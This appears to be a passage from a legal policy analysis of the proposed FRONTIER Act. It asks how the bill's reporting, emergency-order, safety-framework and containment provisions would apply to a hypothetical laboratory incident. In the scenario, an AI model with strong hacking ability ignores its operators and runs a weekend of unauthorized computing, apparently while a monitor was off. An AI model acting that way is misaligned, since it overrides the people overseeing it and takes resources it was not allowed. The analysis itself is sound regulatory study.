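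The FRONTIER Act is the clearest on reporting. It probably covers this model even though the model never left the laboratory, because the bill refers repeatedly to internal use. A lawyer might still argue that the model was not "made available or used in interstate or foreign commerce." After receiving the report, the under secretary could demand a new outside assessment if the developer was in the largest tier. The verifier would recommend repairs, and the developer would have 14 days to explain how it planned to respond, but the bill does not plainly require it to follow the recommendations.

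An emergency order would depend on how a court read two definitions. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Read literally, this means the risk must exist now, though the harm may be years away. The secretary could argue that a model that ignores its operators and is good at hacking already presents such a risk. The developer would reply that "imminent" ordinarily means that harm is close, and that a weekend of unauthorized computing is far from 50 deaths. Without deference, a judge would have to choose the better reading, and the developer would have a good chance of winning.

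That leaves the developer's own safety framework. If the developer had promised to keep the monitor running and ignored that promise, the attorney general could ask a court to enforce it. If the developer had fully complied with a weak framework, the government would know about the incident but might be unable to require a repair before the model ran again. The under secretary could reduce this problem by writing strict minimum requirements for frameworks. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reports that Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, wanted to address it in the statute with language on containing models. If Congress made containment a duty that courts could enforce, the government could act on the weekend's failure without showing that a catastrophe was near.
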